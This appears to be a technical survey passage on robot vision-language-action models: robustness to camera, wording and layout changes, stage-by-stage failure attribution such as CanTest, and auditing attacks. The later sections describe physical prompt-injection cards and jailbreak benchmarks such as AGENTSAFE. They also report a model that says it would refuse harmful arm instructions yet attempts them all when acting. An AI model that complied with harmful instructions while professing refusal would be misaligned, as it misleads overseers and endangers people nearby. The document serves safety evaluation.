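The size of a drop in performance doesn't show which stage caused it. When Wu and colleagues rotated the image, the simulated table stayed where it was. A robot could recognise the red block correctly, calculate its position from the rotated image, and reach for the wrong place. The fault would then lie in the mapping from image positions to table positions, and a better object detector wouldn't help.

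Wu and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2025, describing a mismatch between perception and the physical world. They designed these changes so that the robot would still succeed if it followed its original plan.

The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. A rotation of 2 degrees moves a point at the middle of an image's edge by less than 2% of the image's width. The sideways and vertical shifts moved everything by up to 5%, which should have caused larger errors, but they lowered performance by only 10.9 points. Perhaps the shifts affected fewer of VIMA's inputs, or rotation and cropping disturbed something besides position. One test would be to keep the rotated image but give the robot the correct object positions. If the robot then succeeded, the mapping would be the cause of the failures.

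### The formula for longer tasks

Wu and colleagues also offer a formula to explain why longer tasks are riskier. They assume that the model chooses a wrong action with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, as long as the situation resembles its training data, and conclude that the probability of a mistake over $T$ steps is on the order of $\delta T^2$.

That can't be a useful formula for a probability. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, $\delta T^2$ is 4, and no probability can exceed 1. If the error rate is at most $\delta$ for as long as the robot has made no mistake, the probability of at least one mistake is at most

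$$1-(1-\delta)^T \le \delta T$$

or about 18% in this example.

The square makes sense as a measure of accumulated cost. Suppose the first mistake ruins the step where it happens and every later one. A mistake at the first step costs $T$ steps, a mistake at the second costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of ruined steps is then at most

$$\delta\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\delta\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

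which is 2.1 of the 20 steps. The derivation in the paper has nearly this form, and researchers use similar bounds for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The 2025 version still presents the result as a probability.

The number of steps in a task is not the only thing that affects how much rephrasing lowers the score. Longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail, and the score fell most on "Pick in order then Restore", by 37 points. But "Sweep without Exceeding" can also take several steps, and its score fell by less than 6 points.

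### Restoring the original instruction

The GPT-based agent that Wu and colleagues put in front of VIMA undid much of the damage from rephrasing. They gave it 30 worked examples of original and altered instructions, then ran 50 scenarios of Visual Manipulation for each kind of rephrasing:

| Rephrasing | Success without repair (%) | Success with repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Simple paraphrase | 76.7 | 90.0 |
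| Very long paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.0 |
| New words for colours and patterns | 66.7 | 88.0 |
| New words for objects | 66.7 | 86.0 |

The figures without repair come from the main experiment, which used 150 scenarios. After the repair, the average loss was 9 points, although the paper's text gives 7.

VIMA could do most of these tasks once the wording was familiar again, so the rephrasing had not made the tasks harder. However, the worked examples came from the same task and the same four kinds of rephrasing as the test, so the agent might do worse with other kinds. Wu and colleagues did not try an equivalent repair for images, so their experiment can't show whether language or perception is easier to fix. They left the repair test out of the 2025 version.

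### What newer models lose

Later researchers built much larger tests. *VLATest* (2024) generates test scenes automatically by varying ten settings, including the number of distracting objects, the brightness and the camera's position. Two extensions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, followed in 2025. Both use ordinary changes that a robot might meet without an attacker, rather than searching for the most damaging input.

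*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs with seven kinds of disturbance. The averages here come from its results for each model.

| Disturbance | Average loss (points) | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62.1 | 19.1 to 90.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 44.9 to 87.6 |
| Sensor noise | 39.8 | 9.7 to 70.3 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 15.2 to 60.9 |
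| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 to 72.1 |
| Instruction wording | 25.3 | 14.0 to 49.7 |
| Background | 23.1 | 2.8 to 64.6 |

On average, vision is weaker than language. The four disturbances that mainly affect the image (viewpoint, noise, lighting and background) cause an average drop of 38.6 points, compared with 25.3 for changes in wording. The starting pose belongs to neither group because it changes the image, the joint readings and the path the arm has to follow.

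The camera viewpoint strongly affects this ranking, much as rotation did for VIMA. Without the viewpoint changes, altering the wording reduces performance more than the remaining image disturbances do in five of the ten models. In two of those five, π0 and π0-fast, this is true even with the viewpoint changes included. The viewpoint changes were also large, with some doubling the camera's distance from the scene and others moving it around the scene by 15 degrees or more.

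A second camera can hide a weakness in the first. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, completed 59.7% of tasks after the outside camera moved, while a version without the wrist camera completed 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocks the wrist camera in both training and testing so that the robot can't use an undisturbed view to compensate for the disturbed one. But a builder who wants to predict how the finished robot will perform needs the result with both cameras.

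### Camera changes are still hard in 2026

Newer models do better overall on LIBERO-Plus, but the camera often remains a weak point. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an 87.8% success rate across all disturbances for its world action model. The model completed 91.2% of tasks with reworded instructions and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed object layout.

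These success rates come from a selected set of tests. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of their models could solve, leaving 10,030. *DIVA* (2026) explains that the official procedure trains models only on standard LIBERO demonstrations and runs each test once. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen.

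*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows an even larger gap. Its hierarchical robot has a planner that turns free-form instructions into commands for the action expert, so rephrasings never reach the action expert. The planner could not protect the action expert from an unfamiliar view, however, and moving the camera cut the success rate by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%.

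Some evidence suggests that much of the camera problem comes from the mapping from image to movement. Most VLAs describe movements in coordinates fixed to the world. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead expresses them in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes. This improved performance most when the camera or starting pose changed, and less when the language changed. The result doesn't rule out recognition errors.

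Training on more varied scenes can also help. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, wording and image noise. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with changed starting poses, which the new training data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. At least for this model, the camera weakness came largely from a gap in the training data.

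### Ignoring an instruction can look like robustness

Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus lowered success rates only modestly, but this may not mean that VLAs understand language well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks, which involve different objects. It dropped sharply only on long tasks.

They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object. It had learned to connect the scene with a movement, so rewording the instruction could do little to lower its success rate.

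Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in *LIBERO-PRO* when they replaced an instruction about salad dressing with a meaningless string of letters and the model still reached for the dressing. It also reached for the usual spot when the bottle was gone. LIBERO's standard test encourages this kind of memorisation because it reuses the training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start.

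The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. Plotting success against distance is more informative than reporting a single drop in success, because it shows how large a change the robot can tolerate. A change in position still can't be compared directly with a change in wording.

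An auditor therefore needs to test the robot both with reworded instructions that keep the same meaning and with instructions that change the goal. The robot's behaviour should stay the same in the first test and change in the second. A robot that ignores language passes the first test, so the second is needed to detect the problem.

### When one word matters

In other tests, models reacted far too strongly to wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) changed single words or phrases in instructions and measured the effect in simulation. π0.5 turned on a stove in every attempt when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of attempts when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 56 points for π0.5 and 19 points for π0. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

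Watts and Cui were looking for large effects, so these examples don't show how much a typical rewording reduces performance. The examples are also more likely to include results due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. They expected about 21 significant differences by chance among the 426 pairs of instructions tested on π0.5.

The more reliable finding is the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. On tasks included in π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs produced a significant difference of at least 18 points. On other tasks only 5% did, which chance could explain. Convoluted instructions lowered success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks but made no measurable difference elsewhere. Watts and Cui suggest that the model responds to language only where it has been trained to. If so, a low language loss on unfamiliar tasks is a bad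 sign, because it means the model is ignoring the instructions.

Poor wording can also look like a lack of skill. π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with unfamiliar objects than on tasks with familiar ones. When Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of the gap therefore came from how people had named the unfamiliar objects.

They used this to build a modern version of Wu and colleagues' repair. A language model examined which phrasings had worked on practice tasks and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the robot moved. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, π0's success rate rose by 16 to 27% in relative terms. That is only about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, because π0 initially completed roughly a quarter of these tasks. π0 had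 already received the usual remedy, training on rephrased instructions, so this gain was additional.

For π0.5, rewriting the instruction raised success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and had no effect on the other tasks. A builder can do this without access to the model's weights, but it only helps if the model responds to the instruction.

### When two things change together

Real surroundings rarely change in just one way. Someone may move the camera and also close the curtains. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of disturbances, running 2,000 trials for each condition. They left out language changes because the model's apparent robustness to them was misleading.

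Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no disturbance, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with only one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

Suppose a robot succeeds every time under normal conditions, 60% of the time with a moved camera, and 80% of the time with a noisy image. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 48% of the time with both, and the measure would be zero. A negative value means that the combination does more damage than this, and Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values. Tests that change one input at a time therefore underestimate how often this model fails when several things are slightly wrong.

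The method of judging success also has to stay fixed. In LIBERO, the simulator checks whether the task is complete. Outside a simulator, researchers may use a VLM to judge a recording, and that judge can have the same weakness as the robot. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 2,390 recordings of real robots. With both proprietary and open models, rephrasing the goal could change the verdict on the same movement from failure to success. If an auditor gives the reworded instruction to both the robot and the judge, a change in the measured success rate may come from the judge alone.

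## Replacing one stage's output to find the cause of a failure

To find out why VIMA failed after a small rotation of its camera image, an engineer could give the model the correct object positions and run the task again.

The same test works on any stage whose output the engineer can read and overwrite. It is a form of failure attribution, which means identifying the stage and moment that caused a task to fail. It does not require access to a model's internals, so an engineer using a closed planner can still replace its plan. The hard parts are determining the correct output and returning the robot to its state just before the mistake.

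### Four oracles and four error scores

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanTest, which automates this test for simulated robots that navigate buildings. CanTest instructs the robot, for example, to walk from the kitchen to the living room and then through a green door. The robot receives images from three directions and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. It fails if it stops too far from the target or takes too many steps.

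Chen and colleagues divide the robot's work into perception, memory, planning and decision, where decision means choosing the next movement. Each stage has an oracle that supplies the expected output:

| Stage | What the robot produces | Where the expected output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Names and outlines of the objects in view | A separate image-labelling model |
| Memory | A description of what it has seen so far | The expected labels for the earlier views |
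| Planning | A route | A navigation program with the full map |
| Decision | The next movement | The robot's own previous plan |

An error score measures how far each output is from the expected one. With slightly simplified notation, the score for perception is

$$\epsilon^{p}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(d_n - \frac{|P_n \cap P_n^{*}|}{|P_n \cup P_n^{*}|}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of objects in view at step $t$. A language model rates the difference in meaning between the robot's label and the oracle's, $d_n$. This ranges from 0 for labels with the same meaning, such as "sofa" and "couch", to 1 for labels that contradict each other. $P_n$ is the box the robot draws around the object, and $P_n^{*}$ is the oracle's box. The fraction is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Scores range from −1 for a perfect output to 1 for the worst output. Chen and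 colleagues later rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1.

The other three scores are

$$\epsilon^{m}_t = 1 - s(M_t, V^{*}_{1,\dots,t-1})$$

$$\epsilon^{pl}_t = 1 - \text{nDTW}(\tau^{pl}_t, \tau^{*}_t)$$

$$\epsilon^{d}_t = 1 - [D_t = D^{pl}_t]$$

For memory, a language model rates the similarity $s$ between the robot's description $M_t$ and the list of expected labels $V^{*}$. For planning, nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping) compares the robot's route with the oracle's by matching their points in order, and equals 1 when the routes are identical. For decision, the bracket is 1 if the robot's movement $D_t$ matches the planned movement $D^{pl}_t$ and 0 otherwise.

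The decision oracle has no information about the correct route, so a robot that follows a bad plan exactly gets a perfect decision score. The paper also gives no numerical threshold above which a score counts as an error.

### Blaming the earliest error that matters

Many errors do not make the robot fail. It can mistake an oven for a cupboard, for example, and still find the bedroom. To find which errors caused a failure, CanTest returns to each error in the failed run, replaces that one output with the oracle's and lets the robot continue. The steps before the error stay the same, and the later ones change in response to the correction.

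Let $\tau$ be the failed run and $\tau^{(x,t)}$ the new run after a correction to stage $x$ at step $t$. Then

$$\delta(x,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau \text{ fails and } \tau^{(x,t)} \text{ succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

CanTest blames the earliest error for which $\delta$ is 1:

$$(x^{*}, t^{*}) = \arg\min_{(x,t)\,:\,\delta(x,t)=1} t$$

In an invented example, a robot in a kitchen has five steps to "go down the hall to the bedroom and stop at the window", but it ends up at the living-room window.

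| Step | What happens | Errors | Result if only this error is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot enters the hall. Its plan includes a pointless loop through the dining room, which it drops at the next step. | Planning | Still fails |
| 2 | It sees a bed through the right-hand doorway, labels it a sofa and walks up to the two doorways. | Perception | Succeeds |
| 3 | Its memory now has a sofa on the right, so it plans to go left and enters the living room. | Memory, planning | Succeeds with either correction |
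| 4 | It walks to the living-room window. | Memory, planning | Still fails, as too few steps remain to go back |
| 5 | It stops. | Memory, planning | Still fails |

Correcting any one of three outputs makes the run succeed: perception at step 2, memory at step 3 or planning at step 3. CanTest attributes the failure to perception because it is the earliest of the three. Someone who blamed the first error in the log would have chosen the planned loop through the dining room, which did not affect the outcome.

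The error scores would not have been a good guide either. Suppose the robot sees the bed and a door at step 2. The label "sofa" is 0.6 away from "bed", and the boxes around the bed overlap by 0.8. The door has the right label and an overlap of 0.9. The perception score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.6-0.8)+(0-0.9)\right] = -0.55$$

Adding 1 and halving rescales this to about 0.23. The harmless loop could easily score 0.4. The scores measure the size of an error, not its consequences, so the rerun is essential.

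Choosing the earliest error is a convention. It suits someone who wants to know where the trouble began, but a builder looking for the easiest repair might prefer to fix the memory. The formula also compares only times, so it can't be used to choose between two stages whose errors occur at the same step.

### The blamed stage depends on the search

CanTest also looks for instructions that make the robot fail. A language model writes the first ones from lists of rooms and objects. CanTest then alters them, favouring those with a high score. It usually changes only the target object in a high-scoring instruction, and the destination room in a low-scoring one. The score is

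$$F = F^{f} + \lambda_x F^{c}, \qquad \lambda_x = \frac{\bar{N}}{N_x}$$

$F^{f}$ depends on whether the robot failed, and $F^{c}$ is the rescaled error score of the blamed stage. $N_x$ is the number of failures already blamed on stage $x$, and $\bar{N}$ is the average over the four stages. If the average is 40, perception with 60 failures has a weight of 0.67, and a stage with 20 failures has a weight of 2. The search therefore moves away from stages that already have many failures.

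Chen and colleagues tested three navigation systems, ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego. CanTest found between 23.34% and 33.70% more failures than the best of three other search methods, a version of VLATest adapted to navigation. To compare the causes, they added their oracles and their rule for assigning blame to the other methods as well. These are the failure counts for ApexNav, with the highest in each row in bold. (The decimals are presumably there because the counts are averages over repeated searches.)

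| Search method | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4 | 16.4 | 19.2 | **24.8** |
| BehAVExplor, designed for self-driving cars | 40.9 | **46.4** | 35.6 | 43.2 |
| VLATest | 51.8 | **54.1** | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| CanTest | **72.2** | 66.3 | 52.5 | 59.5 |

Every row uses the same robot and the same rule for assigning blame, but the weakest stage is decision, memory or perception depending on the search. CanTest deliberately balances its search across the stages, so its counts don't show how often each stage would naturally fail. Random testing comes closer, but its instructions aren't a sample of what people ask robots to do. It also found only about 81 failures, so decision's small lead could be chance. The results for MGDM are more consistent, with perception the weakest stage in three of the four searches, including the random one.

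### Why some repairs failed

To check their oracles, Chen and colleagues replaced the output of the blamed stage in each failure and counted how many runs then succeeded. The repair rates ranged from 81.30%, for memory in ApexNav, to 96.69%, for decision in Mem2Ego. They conclude that the oracles are accurate.

But CanTest identifies an error as the cause of a failure only if correcting it has already made the run succeed, so these rates should be close to 100%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the robots behave slightly differently on each run, in which case some of the original corrected runs may have succeeded by chance.

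When a run has many errors, luck could make a harmless one look like the cause of the failure. Suppose a failed run has ten errors, none of which caused the failure, and any rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding. If an auditor corrects each error in a separate rerun, the chance that at least one correction appears to save the run is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The auditor can check for this by also rerunning the task from the same points without any correction, and blaming an error only if the reruns that correct it succeed clearly more often.

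### Blame without a rerun

A real robot can't return to the moment before it knocked over a cup, so researchers often decide which stage caused the failure from the log alone. They use several rules to do this.

In *NovaPlan*, Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026) attribute each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't use. Their system generates a video of a human hand doing the next part of the task, tracks the hand or object in three dimensions and converts the track into arm movements. If a distorted depth estimate produces a useless track, they attribute the failure to depth estimation rather than tracking. In 30 trials with a real robot, 3D tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%. These are failure rates for each module, not shares of all failures.

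Video generation had a failure rate of zero because the system generates several candidates and a VLM discards the impossible ones. For a harder assembly task, only 17 of 64 videos in one layout and 16 of 40 in another were physically feasible. A stage can look faultless because a later check catches its mistakes, and an attacker who could disable that check would expose the weakness.

Another rule is to blame the first error that the robot doesn't correct. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule separately to each unmet requirement, in tests where models control a simulated kitchen robot and must find hidden objects or information. If the robot never finds one object and drops another, each error gets half the blame for the failed run.

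In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for 35 simulated science experiments. They attributed each failure to the earliest error that the model didn't correct and that made success impossible.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took both tests, and their main weakness was different in each. In RoboQuest, 43 to 46% of their failures came from never gathering the necessary evidence and 23 to 31% from wrong decisions. Failed movements and accidental disturbances together accounted for only 26 to 34%. In EmbodiedLab, problems operating the apparatus caused 62 to 80% of every model's failed runs. The categories don't match exactly, but the tasks probably explain most of the difference, since RoboQuest hides things in cupboards and EmbodiedLab requires delicate handling of instruments.

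Both teams also ran tests that support their labels. In RoboQuest, Liu and colleagues gave the three models the hidden information and tested their physical skills separately. The models succeeded in 72 to 81% of attempts, far above their success rates on the full tasks. Gao and colleagues carried out every physical operation for the models on five experiments. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90%. Two weaker models had started at zero, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose to 80% and Kimi K3 to 70%. Giving the models a written method instead did not change their success rates.

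But testing a stage on its own can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra opened only 50% of drawers and cabinets in the separate skill test, but 90% of the relevant ones it tried during full tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have adapted to the controls by the time it attempted the full tasks.

### Human labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, combined AI and human judgement to diagnose the failures of a hierarchical robot, which completed 19 of 100 simulated household tasks. For each of the 81 failures, they looked for the earliest error that the robot did not recover from within three attempts at replanning. OpenAI's coding agent Codex made three independent diagnoses, and people checked them against video, logs and the simulator's record of where everything was.

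Of the failures, 21.0% were attributed to planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1% to manipulation. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 randomly chosen failures, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of a possible 1. This high agreement shows only that the reviewers applied the rule consistently. If they had all seen the same suggestions from Codex, they could have shared its mistakes.

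Wang and colleagues then fixed the stages one after another, without retraining the VLA that moved the robot. Better guidance and memory for the planner raised the success rate from 19% to 29%. Correcting the position of the base raised it to 40%, and fine adjustments to the arm raised it to 47%. Over half the failures had been labeled as manipulation failures, but the fix aimed at manipulation gained the least. These results show that the stage with the most failures isn't necessarily the best one to repair first. They don't prove that the labels were wrong, because the gains also depend on the order and quality of the fixes.

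### Different models fail in different places

Older tests are a poor guide to where today's robots fail. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o completed 56.3% of one set of household tasks when it could choose ready-made actions such as "pick up", but only 28.9% of tasks in which it had to specify the arm's movements. It did just as well on the household tasks without camera images, completing 58.0%. On tasks with low-level movements, removing the images cut models' performance by 40 to 70%. Perception therefore mattered more when the model had to control more of the movement itself.

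*TARSphere* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger analysis. Eight models controlled a simulated humanoid that fetched objects and delivered messages for people, who sometimes changed their requests. With help from a model, the researchers assigned one main cause to each of 2,535 failed runs. Errors in using the robot's tool interface caused 52.9% of Qwen3.7-Plus's failures. Errors about the state of the task caused the largest share of failures for Qwen3.8-27B (48.9%) and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 (46.1%).

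The categories also limit what an analysis can find. CanTest has no category for tool-interface errors, so it would either assign them to one of its four stages or miss them. An auditor should include a category for faults in the connections between stages.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether physical weaknesses caused the lower success rate on changed requests. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash help with movement, grip, locating objects and mapping on 30 delivery tasks. Success rose from 60.0% to 66.7% when the request stayed the same, and from 46.7% to 53.3% when it changed. The gap between the two was 13.3 points with or without the help, so physical weaknesses probably did not cause it.

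### Swapping whole modules

An engineer without an oracle can replace an entire module with another model and compare the success rates. Hu and colleagues did this with hierarchical robots in June 2026 and repeated part of the study with models from other developers. The planner's size made little difference in the repeat too, with success rates of 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% for planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The low-level policy mattered far more. Replacing π0.5 with a copy fine-tuned on a single instruction lowered the success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%, because the copy no longer responded well to other commands.

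Larger planners may make the same mistakes as smaller ones, so planning was not necessarily good enough already. Shared mistakes seem likely here, because letting the main study's planners reason before answering improved the results. Replacing the planner's output with an oracle plan would directly show how much a perfect planner could add.

Hu and colleagues used a partial oracle for perception. They gave the planner a text description that included the simulator's record of which objects were touching. This worked better than any description built from the images alone, so there was still room to improve perception.

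A module swap shows how much a change helps on average, but not why a particular task failed. A practical advantage is that it works on a real robot. Hu and colleagues compared complete systems on a real two-armed robot that had to put fruit on plates of the same colour. Their best practical hierarchy placed 12 of 15 pieces correctly, a simple hierarchy placed 9, and the VLA alone placed 3. The systems differed in several parts at once, so the comparison can't show which part helped most.

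### When two errors must both be fixed

CanTest's rule assumes that correcting one output can make a failed run succeed. Suppose the navigating robot mistakes the bed for a sofa and would also, once in the bedroom, stop before it reached the window. Correcting only its perception gets it to the right room, where it stops too early. Correcting only the later decision doesn't help because the robot is in the wrong room. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so every $\delta$ is zero and the formula doesn't identify a cause.

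Testing pairs of corrections would solve this case but takes many more runs, because a failure with 20 errors has 190 pairs. Trying every combination of stages, with each chosen stage corrected throughout the run, takes fewer runs. Four stages give 16 combinations, including the one with no corrections.

Gao and colleagues ran a small version of this test and found that the effects were not additive. Taking over the physical operations raised the three models' success rates to 90%, 80% and 70%. Also giving the models the written method, which had changed nothing on its own, lowered the rates to 80%, 70% and 40%. The models followed the method without adapting to what was happening. For example, they read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. Correct information can therefore make a robot perform worse if the next stage uses it badly.

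Errors can also stay hidden until someone fixes earlier ones. As Wang and colleagues improved planning and navigation, more of their runs reached the manipulation stage and failed there. A single analysis of which stage caused the failures therefore applies only to the version of the robot tested.

### Oracles outside a simulator

A simulator contains the true position of every object and can restart from any step, but a real kitchen provides neither ability. For real robots, Chen and colleagues suggest computing routes from a map the robot has built, asking people to label the most important moments, or training substitute oracles on logs of good behaviour. Any of these can be wrong, and a wrong oracle can make the faulty stage look sound or make a harmless change appear to fix the failure.

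Some stages are much easier to check than others. For the robot with blocks and bowls, a person can type the correct plan in a few seconds, and tape marks on the table can give the correct object positions. But a person has no comparable way to write down the right motor command for every hundredth of a second. A VLA that goes straight from image to action has no separate plan to replace, so an auditor would have to copy activations inside the model instead.

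### Running the same test on an attacked robot

CanTest studies ordinary failures, and its procedure would need several changes to trace an attack. For example, if CanTest corrected the plan only once, the card that names the wrong bowl would still be on the table, so the robot might read it again and return to the wrong plan at the next step. The auditor has to keep the correction in place for as long as the attack lasts.

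The oracle must also be something the attacker can't influence. CanTest's perception oracle is a neural network that processes the robot's own camera image, so a pattern that fools the robot might fool the oracle too. Similarly, text that the robot copied from the card could influence a language model that scores the robot's memory. In a simulator, the auditor can use the true object positions instead.

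An auditor could then run the test in this way:

1. Run each task twice from the same starting position, once with the card and once without. Repeat this enough times to measure both success rates.
2. Run the task with the card again, but replace one stage's output with the correct one throughout. A plan from the run without the card will do if it still fits the scene. Object positions from that run may be wrong as soon as the arm has moved something.
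3. Do the reverse. Remove the card and insert the plan that the robot produced when the card was there. If the robot now fails, the bad plan is enough to cause the failure by itself.
4. Try combinations of stages, and include reruns without any replacement to measure the effect of chance.

The share of the damage that a correction to stage $x$ undoes is

$$R_x = \frac{S_x - S_{\text{attack}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attack}}}$$

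$S_{\text{clean}}$ is the success rate without the card, $S_{\text{attack}}$ is the rate with the card, and $S_x$ is the rate with the card and the correction. In the earlier example, these rates are 90%, 40% and 80%, so correcting the plan recovers 40 of the 50 percentage points lost to the attack, or 80%. The shares for different stages can add up to more than 100%, because the same attack passes through several stages and a correction at any of them may stop it.

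If planning accounted for a high share of the damage, that would show only that the damage passes through the plan, because it still enters through the card on the table.

The auditor should record where the block ends up as well as whether the task succeeded. A robot that freezes and a robot that puts the block in the attacker's bowl have both failed, but only the second has done what the attacker wanted. A correction that makes the robot freeze instead of putting the block in the attacker's bowl would stop the attack but leave $R_x$ at zero.

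## How harmful instructions pass from language to plan to movement

In the example of the card and the bowls, an attacker interfered with a user's harmless request, but sometimes the user's own instruction is harmful. Completing the task is then the wrong outcome, and the robot may fail because the model refused or only because the arm moved inaccurately. An auditor therefore needs to measure three things: how often the model refuses, how often it produces a plan the robot could use, and how often the robot carries out the plan.

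A model can attempt harmful instructions that it says it would refuse. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost robot arm and gave it three harmful instructions, such as "put the knife in the toy basket", five times each. The model refused none of the 15, attempted all of them and completed four. It never got the knife into the basket, so an auditor who counted only completed harm would have rated that task as safe. When Grover showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it said no all 15 times.

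If the stages follow one another in order, the share of harmful instructions that end in harm is

$$H = (1-r)\,q\,e$$

where $r$ is the share the model refuses, $q$ is the share of the rest for which it produces a usable plan, and $e$ is the share of those plans that the robot completes. A better arm raises $e$, and so raises $H$, even if the model is no more willing to do harm than before. The formula also assumes that a model that refuses does not act, which isn't always true.

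### AGENTSAFE's three rates

In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) measured all three in a simulator. Their test has 45 scenarios and 1,350 hazardous tasks, which threaten people, the surroundings or the robot itself. Each task has six hazardous instructions, for a total of 8,100. Many of the instructions are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

- The *planning rejection rate* is the share of instructions that the model refuses.
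- The *planning success rate* is the share for which it writes a coherent plan that the robot could execute.
- The *task success rate* is the share of tasks that the robot completes. For hazardous tasks, lower is safer.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Grok-2-Vision-1212 and two from Chinese developers. Under attack, GPT-4o rejected 84.94% of the instructions to harm humans, and the robot completed 0.59%. The robot therefore looks much safer when judged by completed tasks than by rejections. About one instruction in seven got past the language stage, but only about 4% of those ended in completed harm. Most of them failed later because of a bad plan or a failed movement.

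GPT-4o's robot completed 11.33% of these tasks without any attack, and far fewer with one. The paper's text says the attacks reduced refusals, but its tables show that refusals rose for four of the five models. A disguised request may look more suspicious than a plain one, or be harder to turn into a plan. Either way, these results are poor evidence that jailbreaks made the robots more dangerous.

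A revised version, *AGENTSAFE* (2026), tested newer models. The table shows results for harm to humans, averaged here over six kinds of attack.

| Model | Refused (%) | Usable plan (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 47.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 33.8 | 22.4 | 3.7 |
| Hunyuan-vision | 31.8 | 27.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.9 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
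| Doubao-1.5-vision | 24.9 | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| GLM-4.5v | 6.9 | 43.3 | 14.5 |
| Step-v1-8k | 1.9 | 44.7 | 14.7 |

(The GPT-5-mini row leaves out one attack, for which the model has the same round figures in all three categories of harm, probably by mistake.)

Qwen-VL-Plus wrote three times as many usable harmful plans as GPT-5-mini, yet its robot completed fewer of the tasks, so which model seems more dangerous depends on whether plans or completed tasks are counted. Claude Opus 4 refused less often than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the two did equally little harm. About half of Opus 4's replies were neither a refusal nor a usable plan. They may have been muddled or blocked by the provider's filters, but the rates aren't enough to tell which.

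According to *AGENTSAFE*, the models recognize hazards but fail to turn that recognition into safe plans. Step-v1-8k seems to fit this, as it had the highest score for matching objects in the scene but almost never refused. However, that score shows only that the model could identify an object such as a knife, not that it understood the danger.

### BadRobot, RoboPAIR and POEX

Three methods for jailbreaking robots appeared in 2024. All three use instructions to produce a harmful plan, which the robot then turns into movement, and none tampers with the robot's motors or sensors. For this reason, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, classes jailbreaks as attacks on planning.

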